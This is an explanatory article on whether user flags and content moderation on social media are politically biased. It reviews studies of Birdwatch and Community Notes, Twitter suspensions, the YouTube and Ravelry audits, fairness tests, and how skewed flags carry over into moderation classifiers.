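Big newspapers could top a list of the most-flagged sites just because they are popular. If readers flagged every site's articles at the same rate, out of irritation or by mistake, the sites with the most readers would collect the most flags. La Repubblica has by far the most flags and also the most traffic. When the counts are divided by traffic, it falls behind Il Messaggero and Lercio.

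This explanation isn't complete either. If readers reported at a constant rate, reports would grow in proportion to traffic, but across the sites Coscia and Rossi analysed, those with ten times the traffic had only about 1.6 times the reports. Smaller sites therefore drew more reports per reader. They may have deserved more, or Facebook's algorithms may have filtered the reports in a way that made them rise less steeply with traffic. The data don't include the flaggers' politics, so they can't show that partisans were responsible.

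It is unclear what the counts measure. The paper describes them as flags in one place and as fact-checks in another, and Coscia's blog post calls them expert fact-checks. Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, which document a later release of the data, list users' reports of false news separately from fact-checks. If the counts are fact-checks, they depend on Facebook's filter as well as on users. Coscia and Rossi argue that the filter supports their case, because it was supposed to remove mistaken flags and reputable newspapers still had the highest counts. That argument depends on how well the filter worked, which they could not test.

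The comparison between the two models is also less decisive than it looks. Coscia and Rossi judged each model by how closely it reproduced the relationship between popularity and flags, and the version without politics did much worse. But all users in that version have the same tolerance for falsehood, so either a source's whole audience flags an item or nobody does. Flags then grow in step with the number of followers, which would by itself explain most of the poor fit. A fairer comparison would have included non-partisan users who differ in how sceptical they are, but the researchers varied individual tolerance only in the partisan version.

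A deeper problem is that the model sets each source's truthfulness at 1 minus its distance from the political centre, give or take 0.05. "Neutral" and "truthful" are therefore almost the same thing in the simulation, and any flag on a neutral source counts as a flag on a truthful one. Coscia and Rossi cite research that links partisanship to inaccuracy, but a general tendency is much weaker than the near-exact match the model assumes. In reality some centrist outlets are careless and some partisan ones are careful, so a flag from an angry partisan will sometimes be deserved.

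The model's more durable contribution is the point that people can't flag what they never see, so a falsehood that circulates only among believers may draw no flags. Later simulations have extended this part of the work. *A potential mechanism for low tolerance feedback loops* lets the two political sides differ in their tolerance for opposing views. In its simulations, sources opposite the less tolerant side receive more flags, and sources that want to avoid flags drift towards that side. This resembles the general readiness to report that several experiments have found among Democrats, although the paper includes the caveat that its results are only as good as the model's assumptions. Coscia and Rossi (2022), in *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media*, find that efforts to avoid flags and backlash can also make users and sources more polarised.

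### A survey of partisan and less partisan flaggers

Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that the wish to be accurate and the wish to help one's party work separately. Both motives favour flagging a false post that helps the other side, so such posts should attract the most flags. Strongly partisan people might then produce more accurate flags than people with little interest in politics, who may not bother to flag anything.

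To test this, the researchers showed 2,380 Americans a single page with 80 headlines in late 2022. Thirty were false political headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes, thirty were true ones from mainstream outlets, and twenty were about entertainment. Half of the political headlines favoured Democrats and half Republicans. Participants could click a red flag under any headline they thought was false or misleading, but had to write an explanation that other users could read. Nearly a third of participants flagged nothing.

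The researchers measured political motivation by combining people's dislike of the other party's voters, how extreme their positions on political issues were, and their scores on a short political knowledge test. The more motivated half of the sample wrote about twice as many flags, and their flags were more often correct. The last two rows below were calculated from the published counts.

| | Less motivated half | More motivated half |
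|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,189 | 1,191 |
| All flags | 5,305 | 10,259 |
| Flags on false headlines | 3,265 | 7,896 |
| Flags on true or entertainment headlines | 2,040 | 2,363 |
| Precision | 61.5% | 77.0% |
| False headlines flagged, per person | 9% | 22% |
| Other headlines flagged, per person | 3.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 80 headlines, 30 were false, so random clicking would have given a precision of 37.5%. Motivated participants caught more than twice as many falsehoods as the others and made only slightly more mistakes, so their flags were more accurate. They were also more biased, with a larger share of their flags going to headlines that favoured the other party.

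The results also roughly test the flagging rule in the bipolar model, Coscia and Rossi's version with partisan users. Under that rule, people should flag accurate news that favours the other side before they flag false news that favours their own. The survey participants did the reverse, and whether a headline was true affected their flagging far more than which party it favoured. Compared with a false headline that favoured the other party, the odds of a flag were 21% lower for a false headline that favoured the participant's own party and 79% lower for a true headline that favoured the other party.

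Several features of the survey probably made participants' flags more accurate than they would be on a real platform. The instructions said that their answers would help researchers advise social media companies, which may have made them try harder to be accurate. They also had to justify each flag in writing, whereas reporting a post takes a few clicks and other users never see the complaint. The false headlines were checkable claims that Snopes had already debunked. Much political content is accurate but lacks context, which makes it harder to judge and gives partisans more room to interpret it as they wish. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited* (2026) notes that such misleading content is considerably harder to identify than plain misinformation.

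The high share of false headlines in the survey also inflates the precision figures. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 posts in a feed are false, and a motivated participant flags false and true posts at the same rates as in the survey. They would flag about 11 of the false posts and 38 of the true ones, so fewer than a quarter of their flags would be correct. For less motivated participants, about one flag in eight would be correct. The motivated group would still be more precise on a real platform, but the 77% figure probably would not hold.

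Some of the apparent effect of partisanship in the combined measure might also come from political knowledge, since people who know more about politics should be better at spotting false political headlines, whatever their motives. Martel and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the three components on its own and got broadly similar results, including for dislike of the other party. But they didn't change anyone's motivation, so the survey can't show that becoming more partisan would make a person a better flagger.

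### The first months of Birdwatch

Martel and colleagues studied a real platform, Twitter's Birdwatch, where contributors flag a tweet as misleading by writing a note about it. Twitter gave them data on the programme's first five months, January to June 2021, when 4,025 applicants had access. The researchers estimated each contributor's politics from the accounts that contributor followed.

Almost three quarters of the contributors never wrote a note. The rest wrote 4,442 notes that called a tweet misleading, and the politically more extreme half of the contributors wrote most of them. The researchers asked two professional fact-checkers to assess 461 of the tweets and a separate group of online workers to judge which party each tweet favoured. The fact-checkers agreed with 79.4% of the notes. Where the contributor's politics were known, the notes divided as follows:

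| Tweet | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| False, favours the other party | 67.1% |
| True, favours the other party | 16.2% |
| False, favours the contributor's own party | 11.8% |
| True, favours the contributor's own party | 4.8% |

Contributors were very partisan in choosing what to flag, with five in six flags going to tweets that favoured the other party. About 81% of these flags were correct, compared with 71% of the flags on tweets that favoured the contributor's own party. But because contributors flagged the other side so much more often, more than three quarters of the wrong flags were on true tweets that favoured the other party.

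Politically extreme contributors to Birdwatch were about as precise as less extreme ones (78.9% of their flags were correct, against 79.1%), but they supplied twice as many correct flags (632 against 314). The survey's finding that motivated people do most of the flagging therefore held on Birdwatch, but its finding that they are more accurate did not. Martel and colleagues conclude that platforms shouldn't try to keep such people out, because a flagging system without them would find far fewer falsehoods.

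The 461 tweets included every tweet with at least three notes, plus 300 others, so they were not a random sample. A tweet that several people have independently called misleading is probably more likely to be misleading, so the overall precision may have been lower. Twitter had also tried to admit contributors with a wide range of views, and because contributors had applied to take part, they may have been more conscientious than people who use an ordinary report button.

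Republican contributors aimed a somewhat larger share of their flags at the other side than Democrats did, and the fact-checkers agreed with Republicans less often. The lower agreement might reflect a left-leaning bias among the fact-checkers. That explanation is less convincing for the survey, where Republicans also flagged more true and entertainment headlines than Democrats did, though they directed a slightly smaller share of their flags at the other side.

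#### Choosing targets and rating notes

Three of the same researchers, Allen, Martel and Rand, had already examined how Birdwatch contributors judged tweets and rated each other's notes in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the programme's first four years, summarises their findings. Contributors were more likely to judge a post negatively if it came from a political opponent, and more likely to call a note unhelpful if an opponent had written it. Partisanship often predicted these judgements better than the content did.

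As in the later study, a partisan choice of targets did not make the flags useless. According to MIT Sloan, the team had professional fact-checkers review 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed on 86% of them. Requiring only one fact-checker to agree is a fairly lenient test, and 57 tweets is a small sample, but the figure is close to the 79.4% found in the larger sample.

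The ratings are a separate source of bias because they determine which notes the public sees. A Republican may write a correct note about a Democrat's false tweet, and Democratic contributors may rate it unhelpful. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that in the pilot, the notes with the most helpful ratings appeared on the site, regardless of the raters' past behaviour. The larger or more active side could promote its own notes and hold back the other side's, even if every note was accurate. X later replaced this method with a bridging algorithm.

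*Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, a later version of the paper by Martel and colleagues, adds an analysis of ratings. It finds that politically motivated contributors provide high-quality ratings and that their participation does not undermine the system's overall results.

### Correct flags that leave gaps

The Birdwatch figures describe only tweets that somebody flagged. They measure precision but not coverage, since nobody checked a sample of the tweets without notes. Contributors may have come across more of their opponents' falsehoods than their own side's, or gone looking for them, so the gap between 67.1% and 11.8% doesn't show that they catch opponents' falsehoods six times as often. But it does suggest that each side leaves many of its own falsehoods for the other to find, and that coverage therefore depends on which side's contributors are looking.

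An invented example shows how strongly. Suppose that ten people see every false post. Each of them flags it with a probability of 6% if it helps the other party and 1% if it helps their own. With five supporters of each party, the probability that at least one person flags the post is:

1 – (0.94⁵ × 0.99⁵) = 0.30

Other audiences give different results, although the people in them behave in exactly the same way:

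| Who sees a false post | Coverage if it helps party A | Coverage if it helps party B |
|---|---|---|
| Five supporters of each party | 30% | 30% |
| Nine supporters of A, one of B | 14% | 43% |
| Nine supporters of the party it helps, one opponent | 14% | 14% |

When A's supporters dominate the audience, the crowd finds three times as many of B's falsehoods as of A's. Checking only the flagged posts would not reveal this gap. Waiting for a second flag before acting is a sensible precaution against careless reports, but it makes the gap much wider. In the same audience, about 10% of B's falsehoods would get two or more flags, compared with only 0.8% of A's, a ratio of twelve to one.

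The last row of the table is closer to Coscia and Rossi's assumption that people mostly see news that suits them. In that row, the crowd misses 86% of the falsehoods on each side. A platform could therefore have the same number of active flaggers from each party and still miss most falsehoods if its feeds rarely show people the other side's posts.

These two effects also explain how the model and the data can both be partly right. Survey participants all saw the same 80 headlines, so the survey tested how people judge what they see, not what reaches them. On that point the data contradict the model, because people did flag their own side's falsehoods and mostly left accurate news alone. The survey could not test the claim that extreme falsehoods stay hidden among believers. Birdwatch contributors did choose what to look at, but they may have sought out the other side's posts in a way that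 ordinary users don't. Other research covered by Mohammadi and colleagues found that contributors tend to focus on posts from influential accounts with large followings, which people on both sides are likely to see, so falsehoods in small, closed circles would get less attention.

The crowd's make-up can also change over time. According to the same review, early Birdwatch notes mostly concerned posts by people who leaned liberal. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that Republicans' posts drew more flags than Democrats' after the programme had grown. This may be partly because the contributors changed, though the posts may have changed too.

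Assigning posts to people removes much of the problem, because they can't skip the falsehoods that suit them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of articles from a set of 207, based only on the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article in full. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other. However, Facebook's algorithms had selected the articles for fact-checking, so a crowd of this kind can only judge articles that something else has already picked out.

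## Why one party is flagged more than the other

On X, posts by Republicans get more corrective notes than posts by Democrats, and in the months after the 2020 election Twitter suspended Trump supporters far more often than Biden supporters. These differences don't by themselves show bias, because the two sides may also differ in what they post, how many people see it and who those people are.

Posts tend to draw more flags when their audience is larger, as it was for the Italian newspapers, or includes more opponents. Differences in content also matter. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports toxic language in 21.4% of right-leaning posts, 18.9% of left-leaning ones and 4.0% of neutral ones. If users reported every toxic post and nothing else, they would report right-leaning posts about 13% more often than left-leaning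 ones. Right-leaning posts were harsher on foreign policy and left-leaning posts on the economy, healthcare and guns, so the totals could shift depending on which issues are in the news.

### Two tests of bias

Research on algorithmic fairness offers two formal tests, which Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, applied to the removal of comments. They work equally well for flags. *Independence* requires equal rates for both sides:

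P(flag | party A) = P(flag | party B)

*Separation* requires equal rates only among posts that break the rules to the same degree, written here as *v*:

P(flag | party A, v) = P(flag | party B, v), for every v

In this invented example, users flag 60% of harmful posts and 2% of harmless ones, regardless of the author's party, but party A's supporters write twice as many harmful posts as party B's.

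| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 60 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Harmless posts flagged | 18 (2%) | 19 (2%) |
| All posts flagged | 78 (7.8%) | 49 (4.9%) |

Users flag A's posts 59% more often than B's, so independence fails, but separation holds. Precision is also misleading here. It is 77% for A and 61% for B, so an auditor who checked only the flagged posts might wrongly conclude that the users are biased against B.

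Equal totals can also hide a bias. If users had flagged only 31 of A's harmful posts, each party would have had 49 flags and independence would have held, but users would have missed 69% of A's violations compared with 40% of B's.

Separation is therefore usually the better test of whether flaggers are fair, although passing it doesn't guarantee a politically neutral outcome. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a platform removes only toxic posts, and neither side is more toxic than the other. The remaining posts gain exposure, and most of them express the majority's views. Readers with minority views then see more posts they disagree with, and people who share those views post less.

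### Early audits of YouTube, Ravelry and Reddit

Jiang and colleagues applied both tests to 84,068 comments under 258 political videos on YouTube. They compared copies of the comment sections from January and June 2018 and treated every comment that had disappeared by June as moderated. Comments disappeared more often under right-leaning videos (4.20%) than under left-leaning ones (2.35%), so moderation failed the independence test.

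To test separation, the researchers estimated each comment's probability of appearing under a right-leaning video, based on the comment's wording, the video's views, likes and dislikes, how extreme the publisher was, and what fact-checkers had said about the video. They then compared comments that had similar probabilities but appeared under videos from opposite sides. Almost no gap remained, with estimated rates of 2.51% under left-leaning videos and 2.52% under right-leaning ones.

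Right-leaning videos had more dislikes, and Jiang and colleagues adjusted for this because disliked videos may attract more flags. But if left-leaning viewers dislike and report these videos out of partisanship, the adjustment removes part of the bias that an audit of flags should detect. The data also don't show whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter deleted a comment. The audit weakens the claim that YouTube's removals were biased, but it can't rule out partisan bias in users' reports.

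A smaller forum produced a different result. In the Big Issues Debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters and other people who work with yarn, members argue about politics and religion. They flag posts that may break the rules, and moderators decide. Most members were liberal, and some conservatives complained of unfair treatment. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, by Shen, Yoder and colleagues, analysed 350,376 posts from 2007 to 2017 to test their complaint.

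Researchers used the "agree" and "disagree" tags on members' posts to identify those with minority views. They also measured how much each post contained the kinds of sentence that moderators most often penalised, such as harsh personal opinions and snippy exclamations. Among posts with the same level of such language, the odds that moderators would act against a post were 5.7 times as high if its author held minority views.

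Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the effect small, with a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.13. An odds ratio of 5.7 is compatible with such a small difference because moderation was rare. If moderators had acted against 0.3% of the majority's posts, for example, that ratio would mean they had acted against about 1.7% of the minority's. They would still have left more than 98% of the minority's posts alone, though its members would have had reason to feel singled out.

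Uneven flagging could have produced this gap even if the moderators were fair. Conservatives were outnumbered, so fewer people had a motive to flag a rude post by a liberal, and the moderators may never have looked at it. The complaints fit this explanation. Most members whose posts were penalized accepted that they had broken a rule, but objected that others had done the same thing without being penalized. Shen and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because flags were private. Their measure of risky language was also rough and may have missed real differences in conduct.

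Moderators can add their own bias. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviewed Justin Huang, a marketing professor who studied comment removals in more than a hundred Reddit communities with two colleagues. They found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Huang says the bias isn't limited to one side, but Reddit leans left on average, so if all moderators were equally biased, it would probably affect conservative comments more.

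The YouTube and Ravelry data are at least eight years old, so they can't establish how today's platforms treat the two parties. They are useful mainly as examples of how a gap can arise with or without bias.

### Suspensions on Twitter

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a *Nature* paper by Mosleh and four colleagues. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

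To measure quality, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics could object that fact-checkers lean left, they also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. Mosleh and Rand, in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022), explain how they built such ratings from a survey of 970 Americans:

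Balanced rating = (Democrats' average + Republicans' average) / 2

Each party's supporters get half the weight, however many of them answer the survey. The Trump group shared about four times as many low-quality links as the other group, by either the fact-checkers' or the laypeople's ratings.

The two ratios are similar, but comparing them isn't a separation test, which would compare Trump and Biden supporters who had shared equally poor news. Twitter may also have suspended accounts for reasons unrelated to the news they shared. Mosleh accepts that the analysis can't rule out bias by platforms. The narrower conclusion is that even a neutral rule against misinformation would have affected Trump supporters more, so the gap in suspensions isn't evidence of bias. The researchers found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 2016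 to 2023 and included 16 countries. But the Twitter users they sampled were unusually political and don't represent conservatives in general.

### Notes on Republican and Democratic posts

Renault and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap would remain if ordinary users decided what was misleading. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that Community Notes contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred the party of each post's author mainly from the accounts the author followed, and used a language model when two methods disagreed or one produced no result.

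| | Republican posts | Democratic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Share of notes rated helpful | 69.79% | 30.21% |
| Proposed notes that earned a helpful rating | 10.41% | 6.78% |

A proposed note may reflect only political disagreement. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, for example, but only 13 were rated helpful. X's bridging algorithm gives that rating only when raters who usually disagree with each other support a note, so Renault and colleagues treat the rating as a sign that the post was misleading. By that measure, 13,658 Republican posts and 5,911 Democratic posts were misleading, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

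Posting more doesn't seem to be why Republicans are flagged more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats posted more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform. The sample counts posts, not views, so Republicans could still be flagged more because more people see their posts. But notes on Republican posts were also more likely to be rated helpful, with odds 63% higher after adjustment for the post's topic and its author's follower count.

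Another possibility is that Democrats dominate among contributors and target Republicans. If so, many of the notes on Republican posts should be weak, raters on the right should reject them, and the gap should shrink between proposal and publication. Instead, it grew from 60% to 70%.

This is a good answer to the charge that one side outnumbers the other, but it doesn't rule out every kind of bias. A note on a Democrat's post needs support from raters on the left. If those raters are more reluctant than raters on the right to admit their own side's errors, more notes on Democratic posts will fail, and the gap will grow even if both parties post equally misleading content. Appel and colleagues and Enock and colleagues found favouritism in opposite parties, so their experiments don't settle which side is more protective.

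Newer data come closer to separating flaggers' bias from real differences in how misleading the posts are. Since July 2024, X users have been able to request a note on a post, and contributors decide whether to write one. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 English-language posts that had drawn at least five requests by May 2025. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to score how misleading each post was, then tested which posts received notes.

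The requests were politically balanced on average. The requested posts had an average author score of –0.035 on a scale from –1 (Democrat) to 1 (Republican). Contributors then wrote notes on 54% of these posts. Among posts with the same misleadingness score and similar other features, the odds of a note were 11.4% higher for authors at the Republican end of the scale than for those at the Democratic end, a difference of about three percentage points for a typical post. The note figures cover all proposed notes, including those that the bridging algorithm never published.

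Separation therefore failed by a small margin, and Chuai and colleagues see two possible reasons. Contributors may prefer to correct Republicans, or Republican posts may be more misleading in ways that the model's score did not capture. The second is plausible because the score matched the majority view of trained student assistants on only 80% of a test sample.

The researchers also controlled for how often the public figures an author followed had made false statements, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If Republicans tend to follow less truthful figures, this adjustment would remove some of the gap between the parties and make it look too small.

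### Whether the yardstick leans left

All these comparisons need a measure of what is false or harmful. If the measure leans left, auditors may conclude that flaggers are fair when they are not. Suppose the auditors in the earlier example had wrongly labelled 50 of party A's posts as harmful. Both parties would then have 50 truly harmful posts. Users would have flagged about 5% of A's harmless posts and 2% of B's, so the example would fail the separation test it passed before.

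Critics can point to contributors' sources as evidence of bias. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) finds that Community Notes mainly cite left-of-centre sources with high ratings for factual accuracy. Chuai and colleagues also found more left-leaning than right-leaning sources, with an average score of about –0.2 on a scale from –1 (left) to 1 (right). Right-leaning sources often had lower accuracy ratings, so contributors may be choosing sources for their reliability rather than their politics. This explanation assumes that the accuracy ratings are unbiased, which some critics may not accept.

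The crowd isn't fully independent of professional fact-checkers. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that contributors often rely on professional fact-checks when writing notes. They also find that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest.

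Fact-checkers choose which claims to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 35,014 statements that Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The false statements were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats, and they more often favoured Republicans. Falsehoods about Democrats may be more common, or fact-checkers may look harder for them. The checked statements alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

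The main reply to the objection is that the gap persists when researchers use different measures. It appears in ratings by fact-checkers, by politically balanced laypeople and by the mixed crowd on X. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reproduced its main result with a second, independent database of site ratings. In 2020–2022, 11.3% of the links that Republican politicians shared led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.3% for Democrats.

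*@Grok Is This True?* found a similar pattern in AI fact-checks. It analysed nearly 1.7 million requests that X users made in 2025 to two chatbots, Perplexity and Grok, the latter from Musk's own company. Republicans made more of the requests to Grok and Democrats more of those to Perplexity, yet both chatbots were more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. The chatbots were far from perfect judges, however, as they agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated and strongly disagreed on 13.6%.

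These measures could still share a bias. Laypeople get some of their information from the news media, and language models learn from text that includes news and fact-checks. The research teams also overlap, since Mosleh is an author of the *Nature* paper, the study by Renault and colleagues, and the study of note requests.

The gap also varies by topic. Renault and colleagues found it widest on health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 63.7%. Republicans were also in the majority on every other topic. Critics might attribute the health gap to verdicts that depend more on official experts, whom many conservatives distrust, but that would not explain the gap on other topics.

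Jiang and colleagues tested how harsh fact-checkers would have to have been on conservatives to change the result of their YouTube analysis. The result held when they counted conservative videos rated "mostly true" as true. When they also counted "half true" videos as true, comment removal appeared biased against the right.

The published counts for Community Notes allow a similar calculation. For the two parties to be equal, 57% of the notes rated helpful on Republican posts would have to be mistaken and none of those on Democratic posts, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, the system could have missed about 7,700 more Democratic than Republican posts that deserved a note. This is more plausible, because about 81,000 proposed notes on Democratic posts were never rated helpful. But neither were about 117,000 notes on Republican posts, and the counts don't show how many notes in either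 group were accurate.

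## How biased flags become a biased classifier

Before a post collects a flag, someone has to see it, judge it harmful and take the trouble to report it. For one viewer and one post, the probability of a flag is therefore a product:

P(flag) = P(sees it) × P(judges it harmful, having seen it) × P(reports it, having judged it harmful)

Politics can affect all three factors behind a flag. Personalised feeds influence who sees a post, ingroup bias influences how they judge it, and supporters of one party may be readier to report posts than supporters of the other. Only the judgement has much to do with harm, and it also varies with the person making it.

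A classifier trained on raw flags learns to predict the whole product. If people flag 2% of the posts with a certain wording, the score that fits the training data best for that wording is 2%, whatever the reason for the flags. Suppose a party's supporters would flag half of the abusive comments about their party and 2% of the mildly critical ones, which is close to what Enock and colleagues measured. All of them see the criticism, but only one in 25 sees the abuse, because it circulates in a closed group of opponents:

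Abuse: 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02

Criticism: 1 × 0.02 = 0.02

The flags don't train the classifier to score the abuse higher. Its input may not show who saw a comment, but a closed group usually has its own slang and favourite topics, and the classifier can learn to treat these as signs that a comment is harmless.

### 10,000 comments about one party

Flags remain biased even if everyone sees every comment. This illustration assumes 10,000 comments aimed at one party, of which 2% are abusive and the rest mildly critical. One average supporter of the party and one average opponent read them all and flag them at the rates from the party experiment by Enock and colleagues.

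| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged (of 200) | 101 | 88 |
| Critical comments flagged (of 9,800) | 196 | 49 |
| All flags | 297 | 137 |
| Precision | 34% | 64% |

As in the earlier example with these rates, most of the difference comes from mild criticism. Precision is lower here because 2% of the comments are abusive instead of 5%.

Real users would file far fewer flags than the experiment's participants did. If both readers filed only one in five of these flags, the supporter's count would fall to 59 and the opponent's to 27, with the same precision. If the supporter still filed one in five but the opponent filed only one in twenty, because attacks on the other side seem less urgent, the supporter would supply about 90% of the flags.

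How much biased flags distort a classifier depends partly on the score at which the platform removes a comment. Suppose a model can tell abuse from criticism perfectly but learns only from the flags of party A's supporters. It would score abuse of A at 50.5%, abuse of party B at 43.8%, criticism of A at 2% and criticism of B at 0.5%. With a threshold of 10%, the platform would remove all the abuse and none of the criticism, so the bias would do no damage. With a threshold of 47%, it would remove only abuse of A. With a threshold of 1%, it would remove all the abuse and criticism of A, but not criticism of B. Real classifiers separate abuse from criticism less cleanly, and many comments score close to the threshold, where a small bias in the labels can decide whether they are removed.

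The way a company turns flags into labels matters too. It might label a comment harmful as soon as anyone flags it. If 50 supporters read a mildly critical comment and each flags it independently with a probability of 2%, the probability of at least one flag is:

1 – 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

If 50 opponents read a critical comment and each has a 0.5% chance of flagging it, the chance of at least one flag is 22%. Almost every abusive comment would get at least one flag, whether supporters or opponents read it. On a popular post, a rule that labels any flagged comment as abusive would therefore put most of the criticism that supporters read in the same class as the abuse. Using the share of viewers who flagged a comment would keep criticism and abuse separate.

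### The posts that reviewers never see

Human review fixes part of the problem. A careful reviewer would reject the supporter's 196 mistaken flags and the opponent's 49, leaving only flags on abusive comments. But the supporter also did not flag 99 abusive comments, and the opponent did not flag 112, so the reviewer never sees them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which labels exist only for items that somebody chose to flag.

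The developer then has to decide what to do with the unflagged comments. Treating them as harmless would mislabel 99 abusive comments, almost as many as the 101 that the supporter found. Leaving them out would train the model only on comments that someone flagged, so it would learn little about ordinary ones.

Reports change which posts a platform removes, so they can change the labels. People don't report at random, so simply comparing reported and unreported posts would mix the effect of the report with the severity of the post. To avoid this, Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, ran a field experiment on Twitter with 6,000 tweets from different users. About 98% contained slurs about disability, and the rest denied the Holocaust. Jiménez-Durán reported a random half of the tweets for breaking the rules on hateful conduct the day after users posted them.

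Within three weeks, Twitter was 66% more likely to have removed a reported tweet than an unreported one. The difference was 1.4 percentage points, which implies removal rates of about 3.5% and 2.1%. The reported and unreported halves were equally hateful on average, but a model trained on Twitter's removals would have received about two thirds more examples of violations from the reported half.

Random reports wouldn't politically bias a classifier trained on them, because the reported tweets wouldn't be worded differently from the others. But partisan users tend to report tweets that mention particular politicians, parties or causes, and a classifier can learn to associate those words with reports.

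The experiment also suggests that a single report usually achieves little, since more than 96% of the reported tweets stayed up. Some of the users who posted them may have received penalties that outsiders can't see, such as a temporary account lock. In 6.6% of the reported cases, Twitter said it had found a violation, but no penalty was visible.

Jiménez-Durán also had people label a random sample of 10,000 tweets collected in August 2020. Fewer than 1% were hateful. Within a month, Twitter had acted against 3.6% of the tweets that a majority of annotators labelled hateful, and 9.1% of those that all annotators did, by removing the tweet or suspending its author. A developer who treated every surviving tweet as harmless would have mislabelled more than nine in ten of the hateful ones. These figures predate Twitter's change of owner, so the rates may be quite different on X today, and slurs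 about disability are a poor stand-in for political abuse.

### When the classifier chooses what to review

Once a platform has a classifier, it can use the classifier's scores to help decide what reviewers look at next, as Meta does. If the reviewers' decisions then become training data, this creates a feedback loop in which the classifier influences the labels used to train its successor.

Suppose attacks on parties A and B are equally common and equally abusive, but reviewers have so far confirmed 101 cases of abuse against A and 88 against B. They now have time to check 200 more comments. If the platform divides these checks in proportion to past findings, 107 will be about A and 93 about B. Reviewers will again find more abuse of A because they checked more comments about A. On average, A's share of the confirmed cases stays the same, so further reviewing doesn't close the gap.

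The gap grows if the platform sends reviewers the highest-scoring comments first. If the model scores attacks on A slightly higher than attacks on B, attacks on A may take all 200 places. The reviewers would then confirm no new abuse of B, and the next model would have even fewer examples of it to learn from.

Human review corrects one kind of error. If the classifier wrongly scores criticism of A as abuse, those comments go to reviewers, who can overrule the classifier, and the next model should make this mistake less often. But nobody reviews the abuse of B that the classifier missed. And when a system removes posts without human review, as YouTube's does at high confidence, the company may learn of a mistake only if the author appeals.

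Labels that were correct when they were made can also become wrong, because communities change their minds about what is offensive. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) points out that even when everyone in a community agrees on the labels, an automated system constrains future speech according to what people found acceptable in the past.

Removals can also change the crowd. In the Reddit study mentioned earlier, *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) examined removed comments from 1.2 million users. In a matched comparison, users whose comments moderators had removed later posted less about politics in the same community. In a simulation, biased removals made the communities more politically uniform. They didn't train a classifier, but if one side withdraws from a community, it will probably submit fewer flags there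 too.

### Classifiers trained on skewed labels

Some early experiments tested how far a model reproduces the views of the people who labelled its training data. Binns and colleagues used about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which paid workers had rated for toxicity. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested each against new ratings from all three groups.

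| Share of toxic comments detected | By men's standards | By women's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Classifiers trained on women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Changing the labels barely changed the classifiers. Both kinds matched men's judgements better, possibly because women agreed with each other somewhat less, which makes their average judgement harder to predict. Averaging several ratings per comment may also have hidden differences between individuals. Binns and colleagues used gender because the data included it, and noted that platforms might care more about whether a classifier flags liberals or conservatives more often. Later work with other groups found larger effects. *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) found bias linked to annotators' age, education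 and first language but could not confirm any linked to gender, according to a summary by Wich and two colleagues.

In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) simulated political bias. They kept 5,147 German tweets that annotators had labelled offensive and replaced 10,420 inoffensive ones with tweets from a radical left-wing network, a radical right-wing network or a neutral sample. Nobody labelled the new tweets. The researchers assumed they were inoffensive by the network's own standards, since members could otherwise have reported them, so the experiment reproduces the selective-labels problem.

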